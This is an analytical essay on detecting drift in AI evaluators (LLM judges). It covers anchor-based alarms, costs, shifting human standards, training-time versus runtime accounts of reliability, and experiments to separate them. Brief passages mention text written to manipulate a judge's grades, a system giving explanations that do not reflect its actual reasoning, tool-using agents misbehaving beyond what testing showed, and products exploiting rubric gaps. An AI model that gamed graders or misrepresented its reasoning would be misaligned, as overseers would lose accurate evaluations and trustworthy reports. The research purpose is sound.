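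An alarm can need far fewer anchors if it compares each item with its own earlier score. Sunkavalli detected a 45-point shift on a 1,000-point scale by rescoring 20 essays, while Li's monitor took about 100 regradings to notice a shift of similar relative size. Some of the difference arises because Sunkavalli ran one planned test, while Li's alarm has to remain valid through continuous checking on several criteria. But Li also compares each anchor's gap with the average gap for the whole set, so ordinary differences between anchors add noise. Subtracting each anchor's original score would remove much of that noise.

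A team could detect a changed evaluator by comparing its old and new scores on the same anchors, even if nobody has graded them. Human grades would cancel out, because the average of (new score − human grade) minus the average of (old score − human grade) equals the average of (new score − old score). The team does need human grades to find out whether the new version is closer to people's judgment than the old one.

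### What the monitoring costs

Grading every item with the cheap evaluator, at $0.000195 a call, costs 12.5% as much as grading every item with the strong one. The strong evaluator's sample adds about 30 percentage points, and the anchors add another 20. The measured total was about 64% of the cost of using the strong evaluator throughout, and as much as 73% with the widest guard window. At 10,000 gradings a day, the shop would pay roughly $10 a day instead of $15.60.

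A sparser arrangement, with few gradings by the strong evaluator and one anchor in twenty, cost 21% but missed most drops in product quality. These figures exclude the cost of human labels for the anchors. A team that already grades everything with a strong evaluator, and wants to keep doing so, would save nothing and would pay 20% more at Li's anchor rate.

### Changes that leave the average gap almost still

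The anchor monitor tracks an average, which can hide shifts in opposite directions. Zhang and Yang found such shifts in Gemma, which was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals but 0.20 more lenient on middling ones and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

Suppose the shop's evaluator changes in the same way and its anchors are spread evenly across the three levels. The average gap moves by (0.80 − 0.20 − 0.43) / 3, or less than 0.06 standard deviations. On a topic where 60% of live answers are weak and the rest are split evenly, the average live score falls by

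0.6 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.35.

The product monitor could well raise an alarm while the anchor scores barely changed, and the verdict would be "system". A wider guard window would help little, because slow anchors aren't the problem. The shop can lower this risk by matching the anchors' mix of quality to that of the live answers, or by keeping separate totals for weak and strong anchors.

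Evaluator drift on a single topic can make the rule fail in the same way, because Li's anchor monitor pools the topics. The pooling rests on the assumption that a change in an evaluator probably affects them all. If the evaluator becomes 0.20 stricter only on refund answers, and these make up 10% of the anchors, the pooled gap moves by only 0.02, while the refund total in the product monitor receives the full 0.20.

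Splitting the anchors among six topics would raise the threshold from 100 to 600 and leave each topic with only about a sixth of the regradings. Li acknowledges the loss of power against topic-specific drift but didn't simulate such drift, so it is unknown how often the rule would wrongly attribute it to a change in the product.

### When the evaluator and the product both change

If both alarms go off within the guard window, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also got worse. This is deliberate, because live scores from a changed evaluator are poor evidence about the product. Li advises drawing no conclusions about the product until the team has re-established the evaluator's baseline.

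Subtracting the anchor shift from the live scores can give badly wrong results when the shift depends on an answer's quality, as in the Gemma example. Another approach is to have the old and new graders score the same batch of recent output. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, did this with human graders of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked on every batch, and another joined in May and scored about half of each later batch.

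Both reviewers scored the same agent within each batch, so the difference between their average scores measured how much stricter one was than the other. The new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. A reviewer that strict who scores half of a batch lowers its average by about 0.40 standard deviations, and the raw scores levelled off in May, as expected. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period, most of which the raw scores didn't show.

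The adjustment assumes that neither reviewer got the harder interviews and that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. If the first reviewer had slowly become more lenient, some of the improvement would not be real. Regrading old recordings would have shown whether this happened. Zhang and Esposito also have some evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

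A team that plans an update can get this kind of overlap by running both versions of its evaluator for a week. After an unannounced change, the old version is usually gone, and the team can compare the two only on items the old one has already graded.

### When people's standards move

Li's human grades are frozen too, so a change in what people expect can't move the anchor gap by itself. If somebody updates the rubric to match the new expectations, the anchor alarm may go off, giving the verdict "judge". That verdict is correct because the evaluator has changed, but only the old grades need fixing, which is why Li also recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

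People's standards can change a lot in a year. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the frozen-item argument to the public who vote on Chatbot Arena. It analyzes 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, and they can vote that both answers are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. The share also rose among returning voters, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the increase.

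Chen and colleagues held the models fixed but not the answers. Each voter writes a new prompt, and people may have been asking harder questions by 2024. The rise in rejections of both answers remained after controlling for language, conversation length and several measures of difficulty, but the data don't include the prompts, so their difficulty can't be checked directly. The data also identify voters by network address, which several people can share. Still, the result suggests that old pass-or-fail grades may go out of date. In 2024, voters' choices between the better and worse model of a pair showed no trend, even as voters rejected both answers increasingly often. A gold set that records which of two answers is better may therefore stay current for longer than one that records whether an answer is good enough.

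Chen and colleagues also found that the shift was similar across models. When they estimated each month's change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for a model shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A shop could likewise use its linked items to estimate how much stricter its graders have become before concluding that the chatbot is worse.

### What "system" and "judge" leave open

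A "system" verdict can have causes other than a worse chatbot. Customers may have started asking harder questions within a topic, which lowers scores without any change in the product. The fault may also be in a part of the live route that the anchors' separate calls bypass, such as a parser that misreads the evaluator's verdicts. Reading a few dozen failed answers should usually show which of these happened.

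The verdict "judge" is just as broad, because it covered both the version change and the stricter prompt, although one replaced the evaluator's weights and the other only its instructions. An anchor gap reflects everything that shapes the evaluator's response, including its serving settings. Sunkavalli's version comparisons have the same limitation. Each model ran on whatever software the hosting platform used for it, so the scores can't show how much of a shift came from the weights.

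If the shop stores the exact text of every request, it can check whether the instructions, the rubric or the accompanying policy changed before the alarm. If none of them did, the change is probably in the weights, the settings or the provider's software, and the anchors can't show which.

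## Two accounts of what keeps an evaluator reliable

An anchor alarm shows that an evaluator has changed, but not whether the cause is in its weights or in something around them. If the shop's evaluator has graded reliably for a year, that record doesn't show which of the two is responsible either, and the shop needs to know before it can decide what to protect.

According to the training-time account, an evaluator grades well because of what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. Its grading should stay reliable when the rubric is reworded or the context changes, and become unreliable when the weights change or the items fall outside the range covered in training. According to the runtime account, good grading depends on the instructions, rubric, examples and context, and on people who keep correcting them. Grading should get worse when people stop making those corrections,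 even if the weights stay the same.

Both accounts are claims about causes, and neither is credible in its extreme form. A model with random weights can't apply any rubric, and a model can't learn from past training that the shop shortened its refund window yesterday. The accounts differ over which changes affect grading most, for better or worse, among those a working evaluator is likely to encounter.

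### Where the names come from

The two names label positions found across several literatures, most of which concern AI systems in general. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, contrast training-time alignment, which puts principles of behaviour into a model's weights, with runtime guardrails, which check an AI agent's actions against rules while it works. They also say that language models reason about rules afresh each time from the context, rather than absorbing them as people do.

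A forum post, *Alignment Is Not What a Model Has*, takes the runtime view further. It argues that training gives a model its starting tendencies, while the instructions, roles and earlier turns of a conversation determine which of these it follows. The post presents no data, but it does describe evidence that would count against its view, such as experiments showing that long conversations rarely pull models away from the priorities they learned in training.

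Writers on alignment also distinguish static alignment, where a model keeps the goals it had at the end of training, from dynamic alignment, where its goals follow what people currently want. This distinction is about whether the evaluator's target changes, not what keeps it reliable. The shop's evaluator can use the same weights with a static target, such as "Fail any answer that offers a refund after 30 days", or a dynamic one, such as "Fail any answer that contradicts the attached policy", as long as somebody attaches the current policy. A company could also give its evaluator a dynamic target through the weights alone by retraining it every week on the latest human grades.

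### The case for the weights

If reliability comes from training, a model trained to grade consistently should contradict itself less than its base model. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such an evaluator from the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. It first learned from grading records that each contained a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. It then saw pairs of verdicts on answers whose order, length or formatting had been altered, and learned to prefer the verdict that ignored the alteration. Finally, it was rewarded when the scores it gave two answers separately agreed with its choice between them in a direct comparison.

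After training, the separate scores and the direct choices agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the original model. The rate was 53.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model nine times the size. Agreement with human annotators on an outside test set, PandaLM, rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out any one of the three stages lowered that agreement by one to three points.

The PandaLM result is the stronger evidence. The consistency test shared no items with the training data but was produced by the same process, so it shows little about how the evaluator handles unfamiliar work. Even on that test, the trained evaluator gave contradictory verdicts about a third of the time. Yang and colleagues also describe the verdict as depending on the item, the mode of grading and the context, which includes the rubric, so even the best-trained evaluator still needs somebody to give it the right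 rubric.

Singh and colleagues, whose trained evaluators did worse on answers from newer models, also measured how much retraining helps. Training on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. The gain was largest when training contrasted good judgments with bad ones, and small when the evaluator only imitated good ones. The retrained evaluators lost little accuracy on older answers, and some improved. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old evaluator worked about as well on the newer answers as training a new one.

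These results fit the training-time account, because what the evaluator was trained on determined what it could grade well. The evaluators' weaker performance on unfamiliar questions also fits this account, because it suggests that part of their skill was tied to the questions they had trained on.

But an evaluator that needs retraining whenever products improve also depends on upkeep, even though that upkeep changes its weights. Singh and colleagues did not try giving the old evaluators new instructions or examples, so it is unclear whether the shop could get the same benefit by editing a prompt.

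Comparisons of many models further support the view that the weights keep an evaluator reliable. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and decide whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the verified answers. On the exam questions, two evaluators that differed only in their model disagreed on 4.1% of verdicts on average, compared with 2.5% for two that differed only in how detailed their prompt was. On the 47 most disputed items, the figures were 36.5% and 17.5%. Each model's tendency to rate too high or too low also carried over between sentiment and toxicity, as one would expect if it came from the weights.

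### The case for the surroundings

The same study contains some of the best evidence for the runtime account. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of an evaluator's mistakes in which it passes a wrong answer. A long prompt with detailed principles and examples cut leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed. At the study's average accuracy of 96.5%, an evaluator makes about 21 mistakes on 600 items. When leniency drops from 81.3% to 52.4%, the number of answers it wrongly passes falls from about 17 to 11, and the number it wrongly fails rises from 4 to 10. Its pass rate therefore falls by two percentage points even though its accuracy is unchanged.

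The accuracy figures call for some caution because every evaluator could see the verified answer, and for most items the reference verdict was whatever at least 90% of the evaluators had agreed on. The ranking of the models by quality was also unstable. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first of the ten under four of the twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale, and ninth under two others. A company that chose its evaluator from one of these rankings might have chosen a different one if the rating scale had changed.

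*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model's resistance to text written to manipulate its grades also varied greatly with the prompt template. Models tuned specifically for judging were, as a group, no harder to manipulate than general-purpose ones, which counts against the idea that specialised training makes an evaluator reliable in every respect.

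Other changes around a fixed model have similar effects. In *AgentJudgeBench*, replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one evaluator's agreement with the reference grades by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, more than its run-to-run noise could explain. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that an evaluator agreed with itself less often on identical prompts when it ran inside an agent harness (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) than when they called it directly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* concludes that "the judge" is the combination of a model and its prompt.

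### How the two causes combine

That conclusion raises a problem for both accounts, because a prompt's effect may depend on the model. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, measured this with more than a million scores. Four open-weight models graded translations, summaries and other texts in 27 languages under nine prompting strategies. Most of the texts were human-written references, so when two evaluators scored the same text differently, the difference came from the evaluators and not the quality of the text.

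The choice of model accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for another 5.6%. The interaction arises because a strategy affects different models differently. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the graded text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. On mathematics, the interaction accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. Gemma contributed much to these figures because it scored unusually low under the plainest prompt and recovered under the others.

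With an interaction this large, it makes little sense to ask what share of an evaluator's reliability comes from its weights, because the answer depends on which models and prompts the researchers compared. Four similar models and nine very different prompts, for example, would make the prompts look more important. These studies also compare evaluators at a single point in time, so they show what makes evaluators differ from each other, which may not be what keeps one evaluator reliable as months pass.

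### Spizzirri's argument about closed specifications

The runtime account also predicts that grading decays without upkeep. The most developed argument for a claim of this kind comes from Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, which is about the values of AI systems in general. A specification here is any formal object that stands for what people want, such as a list of principles or a reward model, which scores a system's outputs during training. Spizzirri argues that a fixed one can't keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous, and builds the case on three philosophical problems:

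- **The is-ought gap.** David Hume observed that facts alone never establish what ought to be done. When a person prefers one answer to another, the choice may express a conviction, a whim or a misreading. The record looks the same in each case, and collecting more records doesn't settle which it was.
- **Value pluralism.** Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. Any formula that ranks every outcome must therefore override some genuine conflicts between values.
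- **The extended frame problem.** A system's own use changes the world that its values were written for, and sometimes the meaning of the words. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, by which they mean that it explains itself clearly. If it later learns to write clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" has two meanings, and the original specification can't choose between them.

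Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies defeat one another. Richer data about people's choices is meant to narrow the is-ought gap, but the data records conflicting values. A system can keep several objectives to respect pluralism, but its operation changes what those objectives mean. Fresh data is meant to keep up with such changes, but people express their new preferences using the old concepts.

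Spizzirri argues that a system falls into the trap when the process its specification governs stops revising that specification. Retraining on a schedule doesn't prevent this, because the system works towards a fixed target between updates. Adding new information to the prompt doesn't prevent it either, because that information disappears when the session ends and doesn't change the weights. Spizzirri calls for a system that can use continuing contact with people to revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective.

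This makes the argument hard to use in support of the runtime account. A team that edits its rubric every month is doing the upkeep that the runtime account recommends, but by Spizzirri's standard it only replaces one closed specification with another. A rubric that nobody revises is also as closed as a set of frozen weights.

### Does the argument apply to evaluators?

The first two problems matter much less for the shop. Its managers decide the refund policy rather than infer it from anybody's behaviour, so an evaluator is right to fail an answer that promises a refund outside the allowed window. They can also decide that accuracy matters more than brevity. Both problems remain for vaguer criteria, such as whether an answer is considerate, because the gold grades for these only record what a few people happened to accept.

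The extended frame problem is more serious. When a company trains its product to satisfy a frozen evaluator, as in Zhou's experiment, the evaluator's approval helps produce answers that it can't judge properly.

Even so, scheduled revision may be enough. Suppose each month another 1% of the shop's answers fall under a standard that has changed since the last revision. A rubric revised every quarter would then misjudge at most about 3% of answers for that reason. The rubric is closed between revisions, as Spizzirri says, but the shop can tolerate an error of that size. Scheduled revision fails if the product finds and exploits gaps in the rubric faster than people can repair them, which is Spizzirri's main worry about highly capable systems.

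Spizzirri also allows that closed specifications are often adequate for tools that are bounded, task-specific and monitored from outside. The shop's evaluator fits this description, since it only passes or fails one kind of answer and people regularly check its grades. Many deployed evaluators probably fit it too. An evaluator stops fitting when the human checks lapse or become a formality, and the case for a closed specification is weaker when the evaluator's grades train the next version of the product.

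The evidence Spizzirri cites is inconclusive for evaluators. It comes mainly from experiments in which AI agents with access to tools misbehaved more than ordinary testing had suggested. The experiments included no system with an open specification for comparison, so they can't show that closed specifications caused the misbehavior. Spizzirri accepts that a single closed system would refute the theory if it stayed aligned as it gained capability and autonomy and met new conditions. Spizzirri also accepts that the strongest objection to the theory is that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution.

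Spizzirri leaves a further difficulty unsolved. People who monitor an open system need a standard to monitor it by, and that standard may itself become closed. A frozen gold set is a small example. Only a modest claim therefore clearly carries over to evaluators: a fixed standard goes out of date when the work or people's expectations change, and somebody outside the evaluator has to notice.

### Stability, correctness and cause

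Arguments about reliability often merge the questions of whether an evaluator's behaviour is stable, whether it is correct by today's standard, and what causes either. An evaluator can be stable or correct without being both. One that gives every item the same label is perfectly stable but often wrong. The detailed prompts that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested changed the pattern of verdicts without making them noticeably more or less accurate. If a refund policy changes and an evaluator starts to fail responses that promise 45-day refunds, it is less stable but more correct than an evaluator that ignores the change.

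If the shop's anchor grades hold steady for a year in which the weights, instructions and settings all stayed the same, the result fits both accounts equally well. Evidence about the cause of that stability comes from changing one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

The distinction also clarifies what decay can mean in the runtime account. If an evaluator has fixed weights and instructions and starts every call afresh, its anchor grades should stay the same when upkeep stops. Its agreement with fresh human labels should decline as new kinds of answer arrive or people's standards change. An evaluator that keeps notes or looks up its own past verdicts is an exception, because its context can change without anyone editing it.

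### What each account predicts

The table assumes that only one thing changes at a time and that every call starts afresh. "Instructions reworded" means the wording or layout changes but the policy doesn't. If the policy changes, both accounts predict a good evaluator's grades will follow it. The new items are a kind that neither the training nor the rubric covers, and people's standards stay the same.

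The canary prompt contains the full instructions, and the team running the evaluator compares the probabilities of the possible responses. This comparison can detect changes far too small to affect a grade, so it can't help decide between the two accounts. Changes in the incoming items can help decide between them, but only after someone tries a remedy.

| What changes | Check | Training-time account | Runtime account | Do they agree? |
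|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anchor items | Grades shift | Grades mostly hold | No |
| Weights | Canary prompt | Response changes | Response changes | **Yes** |
| Weights | Fresh human labels | Agreement with people changes | Agreement mostly holds | No |
| Instructions reworded | Anchor items | Grades mostly hold | Grades shift | No |
| Instructions reworded | Canary prompt | Response changes | Response changes | **Yes** |
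| Instructions reworded | Fresh human labels | Agreement mostly holds | Agreement changes | No |
| Incoming items | Anchor items | Grades hold | Grades hold | **Yes** |
| Incoming items | Canary prompt | No change | No change | **Yes** |
| Incoming items | Fresh human labels | Agreement falls until the evaluator is retrained | Agreement falls until somebody updates the rubric and examples | **Yes** on the fall, no on the remedy |

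## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

Routine monitoring can't distinguish between the two accounts, because steady anchor grades fit both while the weights and instructions stay the same. When changes do occur, they often coincide. A team may adopt a new model and rewrite the rubric in the same week, so either change could have caused a jump in the anchor grades. Upkeep records can't settle the question either, because staff correct the rubric most when the evaluator is doing badly. Heavy upkeep would therefore go along with poor accuracy even if every correction helped.

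A deliberate experiment avoids these problems, and five designs are worth considering.

### Crossing the weights with the instructions

In the most direct experiment, the old and new weights each grade the same anchor items under two sets of instructions, which gives four combinations. The anchors need gold grades because the experiment measures the accuracy of each combination. The temperature, parser, serving software and policy text attached to each item stay the same.

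The shop could use its current rubric as one set of instructions, including the clarifications and worked examples that staff have added over the past six months. The other set could be the rubric from six months ago, to simulate reduced upkeep. Both versions must state the same policy, because neither account implies that an evaluator would apply a rule it has never seen.

The training-time account predicts that accuracy depends on the weights and hardly at all on which copy of the rubric the evaluator reads. The runtime account predicts the reverse. Suppose the results were as follows (the figures are invented):

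| | Maintained rubric | Six-month-old rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| New weights | 0.84 | 0.70 |

With the maintained rubric, the new weights cost 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. With the old weights, the neglected rubric costs 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. If the two losses simply added up, the evaluator with both changes would score

0.90 − 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.82.

With both the new weights and the old rubric, the evaluator scores 0.70, which is 0.12 lower than adding their separate effects would predict. Statisticians call this an interaction. It also appears when the effects are multiplied instead of added. The new weights multiply the error rate by 1.6 and the old rubric multiplies it by 1.2. Together they would give an error rate of about 19%, but the actual rate is 30%.

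Neither account explains this pattern alone. If reliability came only from the weights, the neglected rubric would do little harm to either version, but it lowers the new version's accuracy by 0.14. If reliability came only from the surroundings, changing the weights would do little harm under either rubric, but it lowers accuracy by 0.18 under the old rubric. The pattern would make sense if the old weights already handled most of the cases that the clarifications cover. Either one would then be enough for those cases, and accuracy would fall sharply only when the shop lost both.

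A team that tested one change at a time would conclude that each was fairly harmless. It would also have no good way to say how much of the total loss of 0.20 is due to the weights, because their share is 0.06 if they change first and 0.18 if they change second.

An interaction takes more data to measure than a simple difference. With 200 different anchors in each combination, the extra loss would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is barely small enough to distinguish a 12-point loss from zero. Grading the same 200 anchors in all four combinations usually narrows the margin, because differences in difficulty between anchors largely cancel out.

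The result can mislead if the instructions suit one set of weights. Staff wrote the clarifications after seeing the old evaluator's mistakes, so the new weights may look worse than they would with a rubric written for them. A third rubric, tuned to the new weights with the same effort, would test this. The problem is probably smaller within a model family. When Mehrabi and colleagues compared average scores under different prompting strategies, the two Qwen models' averages correlated at 0.82, while Gemma's correlations with the other three models were between −0.17 and 0.03.

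Two rubrics also cover only a few of the ways instructions can differ. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes a fuller design. Three models each marked the same 146 assignments under 27 prompts, with a separate call for each assignment and prompt. The prompts varied in how specific the criteria were, whether they tried to stop marks from bunching in the middle, and whether they asked for one overall judgement or broke the task into parts. The basic task instruction and the order of the prompt's parts stayed the same. This produced 11,826 markings, a number that would be impractical with human examiners. But the models were different products, not successive versions of one evaluator.

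The experiment requires running the old and new weights on the same software after the new version is released. A team can store both if the models are open-weight, but with a hosted evaluator it would need the provider to run both on one system and confirm that nothing else differed. Otherwise the old version may become unavailable, as it did for Sunkavalli, or the comparison may mix the effect of the weights with that of the serving software.

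Some existing experiments come close to telling the two accounts apart. Zhang and Yang ran both Mistral versions under two equivalent wordings of a rubric, and the update cut the spread of scores by about two-thirds under one wording and 40% under the other. This is an interaction between version and wording, but it is in spread rather than accuracy, and an equivalent wording doesn't represent neglected upkeep. Sunkavalli had 11 hosted evaluators, including several pairs of versions, grade essays with a paraphrased rubric. The paraphrase mostly preserved their order from harshest to most lenient in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89) but less well in English (0.56). *Who Drifted* changed the version and the prompt separately but never together, so it tested only three of the four combinations.

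### Stopping upkeep for part of the workload

The runtime account claims that grading decays without upkeep. That decay should appear on new work, so old anchors can't test the claim. Instead, the operator can keep the evaluator's weights fixed and randomly assign customers to two groups. The operator keeps updating the rubric and adding human corrections to it for one group, and freezes it for the other. Each month, people grade a random sample of recent answers from both groups without knowing which group each answer came from.

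If the training-time account is right, the evaluator should remain about equally accurate in both groups. If the runtime account is right, the group without upkeep should fall behind, and the gap should widen as new kinds of question arrive. A month with no new kinds of question can't distinguish the two accounts, since neither predicts a gap in that case.

As in the crossed experiment, policy changes have to reach both groups. If the shop trains its chatbot on grades from both groups, mistakes in one will also influence the answers in the other. Some updates make a rubric worse, so the result measures the effect of this team's upkeep rather than upkeep in general.

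The experiment is slow and needs many labels. By the earlier calculation for independent samples, telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 540 labels per group. It also leaves some customers with a possibly worse evaluator. A cheaper version has the evaluator grade every answer twice, once with each rubric, and acts only on the maintained rubric's verdict. People then need to label only answers on which the two verdicts differ, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the verdicts differ on 6% of answers, and in a random 100 of those, people side with the maintained rubric 75 times. The maintained rubric is then more accurate by

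0.06 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. This version can't show what happens when the neglected evaluator's mistakes feed back into the chatbot. For that, the shop needs the two separate groups, and ideally a separate chatbot for each.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, ran a similar experiment in the laboratory. Their evaluators rated streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations for problems such as bias and toxicity. In one arm the prompt never changed. In the others, an optimisation program could revise it after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the human scores seen so far. When the team changed the mix of human scores in the stream, repeated revision could restore the evaluators' lost agreement with people. No revision method or schedule was best in every setting.

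Since the weights stayed the same, the recovery must have come from the instructions, as the runtime account predicts. But nobody retrained an evaluator on the same human scores, which might have worked as well or better. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback was also unrealistically good. An averaged human score was available immediately for every turn, whereas a team running a deployed evaluator gets a few labels that arrive late and conflict. They also did not randomly assign any live work to a control group without upkeep.

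### Clearing an evaluator's memory

This design applies to evaluators that keep notes or look up past cases. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of memory. Process memory builds up during a single evaluation, and artifact memory holds files and reports from the case that later steps reopen. Experience memory stores lessons from past evaluations, such as a collection of common failures or a template for critiques. Experience memory is the best kind to clear because it carries over between cases. Clearing the notes an evaluator needs to finish its current case would only break the evaluator.

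The team copies the evaluator, empties the copy's memory and has both versions grade the anchors using the same weights and written instructions. The training-time account predicts nearly identical grades. The runtime account predicts a shift, but not its direction. If the memory held useful corrections, the copy's accuracy will fall. If the memory had gradually made the evaluator drift, the copy's grades will return to their original values. Either result shows that the memory affected grading, and comparing both sets of grades with the gold grades shows whether it helped.

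The anchors must stay out of the memory, or the evaluator with the full memory may repeat an old verdict. An empty memory also shortens the prompt, which may change the grades by itself. In the fact-packet experiments described earlier, uninformative text of the right format was enough to change the grades. A third copy of the evaluator, with a memory of the same length filled with unrelated cases, would control for this.

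Clearing an evaluator's whole memory at once can hide the memory's effect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of past cases separately from their recorded outcomes and found that strong past cases made a new case look weaker by comparison, while past approvals made another approval more likely. If these effects cancelled out, an evaluator would give the same average grade with a full memory as with an empty one, even though the memory affected individual decisions. The team should therefore also try removing only the outcomes and leaving the facts.

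*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* separates influences in a similar way. In one condition, the evaluator received only the task, answer and rubric. In another, it also received a random earlier score, presented as genuine. An intermediate condition separated the effect of that score from the effect of presenting the answer as a revision. All the random scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high earlier score would have the opposite effect.

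If the evaluator grades the anchors in one long conversation, their order matters too. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge 21 items in a single conversation, so that earlier answers became context for later ones. When the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. A perfect evaluator would also say "no" more often as the items got worse, although the paper describes the rise as drift. When positive and negative items were interleaved, the verdicts leaned towards "no" overall but showed no significant trend. The safest choice is to present the anchors in several different random orders.

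Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, provide the most relevant measurements of how accumulated lessons affect grading. Their evaluator, built on GPT-4.1, uses a set of general principles to write instructions for each new item, and revises those principles after every four items by criticising its own verdicts. They compared it with the same system with its principles frozen at the start. On one benchmark of questions about images, revision raised accuracy from 66.1% to 74.5%. On another, accuracy went from 81.5% to 79.9%. The lessons changed the grading while the model's weights stayed fixed, but didn't always improve it. The memory started empty and was only allowed to fill, so the experiment didn't test whether emptying it again would reverse the change.

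### Exchanging evaluators and items across time

In this experiment, an archived evaluator and today's evaluator each grade archived answers and today's answers. One current panel of people has to grade all the answers without knowing their dates, so that a shift in human standards doesn't distort the comparison.

The exchange changes the weights and the rubric together. To separate their effects, the archived evaluator must grade today's answers twice, once with its own rubric and once with today's. Suppose it is right 80% of the time with the archived rubric and 87% with today's, while today's evaluator is right 89% of the time with today's rubric (these figures are also invented). Changing the rubric alone then closes seven of the nine points, which favours the runtime account. If the archived evaluator reached only 81% with today's rubric, the training-time account would look better.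 Running today's evaluator with the archived rubric as well would show whether the gains from the weights and the rubric overlap, as in the crossed example.

Today's evaluator will have an unfair advantage if it was trained on the archived answers. The archive also has to include the weights, the policy documents and the code that assembled the request, because an old prompt is of little use without them.

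Singh and colleagues come closest to running this exchange, though they simulated the passage of time. They took evaluators trained on older models' answers and others trained on newer models' answers, and tested both groups on both kinds of answer. If the newer answers were just harder to judge, evaluators trained on them should have found the older answers easier. On the maths problems, all but one of these evaluators did worse on the older answers, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses reported earlier.

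Moving from older to newer answers generally hurt more than moving from newer to older ones. These results support the training-time account on only one side of the comparison, because the experiment had no archived and current rubrics to exchange. Its questions also had verifiable answers, so no human standard could change.

### Training evaluators differently and running them alike

The last design varies only the training. A team trains several evaluators from one base model, using different methods or data, and gives them all the same instructions, settings and context. The evaluators then grade both familiar items and items of a kind that neither the training nor the rubric covers. For example, the shop might start renting out furniture and have the evaluators grade answers about damage deposits.

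If training keeps an evaluator reliable, some evaluators should lose much less reliability on the new items than others. If the evaluator's surroundings keep it reliable, all of them should lose about the same amount. The experiment has to compare losses because an evaluator that was already better on familiar items will probably be better on new ones too.

The evaluators will almost certainly differ somewhat, even if only the random order of their training data varies, so the team needs several training runs per method. It also needs a runtime change for comparison, such as adding a paragraph on damage deposits to every evaluator's rubric. If that paragraph removes most of the difference between the evaluators, then training mattered mainly because the rubric was incomplete. Identical instructions can also be unfair, because a checklist rubric gives an advantage to an evaluator trained on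 checklists.

Singh and colleagues also carried out much of this design. On unfamiliar questions, evaluators trained only to imitate good judgments usually lost the least accuracy, and the largest of the three base models lost the most under each training method. No method was consistently the most robust to answers from newer models. So training affects how well an evaluator judges new work, but a method that helps with one kind of novelty may not help with another. The experiment didn't also vary the instructions, so it can't show whether a better rubric would have helped more.

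### Evaluators that learn during deployment

All five designs assume that the team can change the weights and the surroundings separately. That assumption fails for an evaluator whose weights update as it works, because human corrections then change the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from an ordinary memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. When such a system fails, the cause could be the original training, the later learning or the interaction between them. The article adds that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

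If an evaluator keeps learning from corrections, its operator could save a frozen copy of the weights every week and have both the frozen copy and the updated evaluator grade the same recent answers under the same rubric. The difference between their grades measures the effect of what the evaluator learned after the copy was saved. It can't be used to decide between the two accounts, because it can be attributed to the new weights under the training-time account and to the corrections that produced them under the runtime account.

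If the evaluator learns from every item it grades, it will gradually train on the anchors and may get better at grading them without improving on other items. The team should have a saved copy of the evaluator grade the anchors with learning switched off.

### What the experiments can't separate

Even with fixed weights, the two causes can't be fully separated, because instructions work only through abilities the model gained in training. Jwa and colleagues found that their method worked poorly with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged competently with a fixed prompt but often failed to write valid instructions once its principles had changed. A researcher testing this model might conclude that accumulated lessons are useless, when the real problem is that the model can't turn them into instructions. Trained abilities, in turn, can be observed only under some set of instructions, so no experiment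 can measure the weights on their own.

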